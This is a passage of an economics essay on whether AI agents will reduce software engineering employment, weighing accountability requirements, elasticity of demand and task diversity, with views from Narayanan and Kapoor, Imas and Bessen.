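There is less evidence about whether AI can decide what to build. People at Anthropic still direct their agents' work, but this doesn't show that agents couldn't do more of it themselves. The claim that AI can't decide and check is therefore the weaker part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and it gets weaker as models improve.

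They answer that ability isn't the main obstacle. Even if AI becomes reliable, society can keep people accountable through law, policy and professional norms, as liability law and industry regulation already do in part. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

Accountability can keep people in charge without preserving many jobs. A law might require an engineer to approve each release without limiting how many releases one engineer could approve. Similarly, a crane needs a human operator but moves loads that would otherwise take many labourers. The number of crane operators depends on how much people want to build, and the number of engineers likewise depends on how much software people want.

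Even if demand for software is elastic, employment may fall if AI does nearly all the work. Suppose agents cut the human hours needed for a program by 95%, but its price falls by only 80% because computing, sales and support still cost money. At a demand elasticity of 1.74, buyers would want about 16 times as much software, but producing it would take 18% less human labour than before. If the price had also fallen by 95%, employment would have risen to about nine times its old level.

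In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, Imas adds that the outcome depends on how many tasks a job has as well as on demand. He is more worried about trucking and warehousing than many people are. Engineers do many different tasks, which protects them as long as AI leaves some of the important ones to people.

Bessen acknowledges that if AI takes over all of engineers' tasks, demand for software will no longer affect their employment. He found that automation had rarely replaced an occupation completely. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But he limited his forecast to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later be able to replace people completely in many more occupations.
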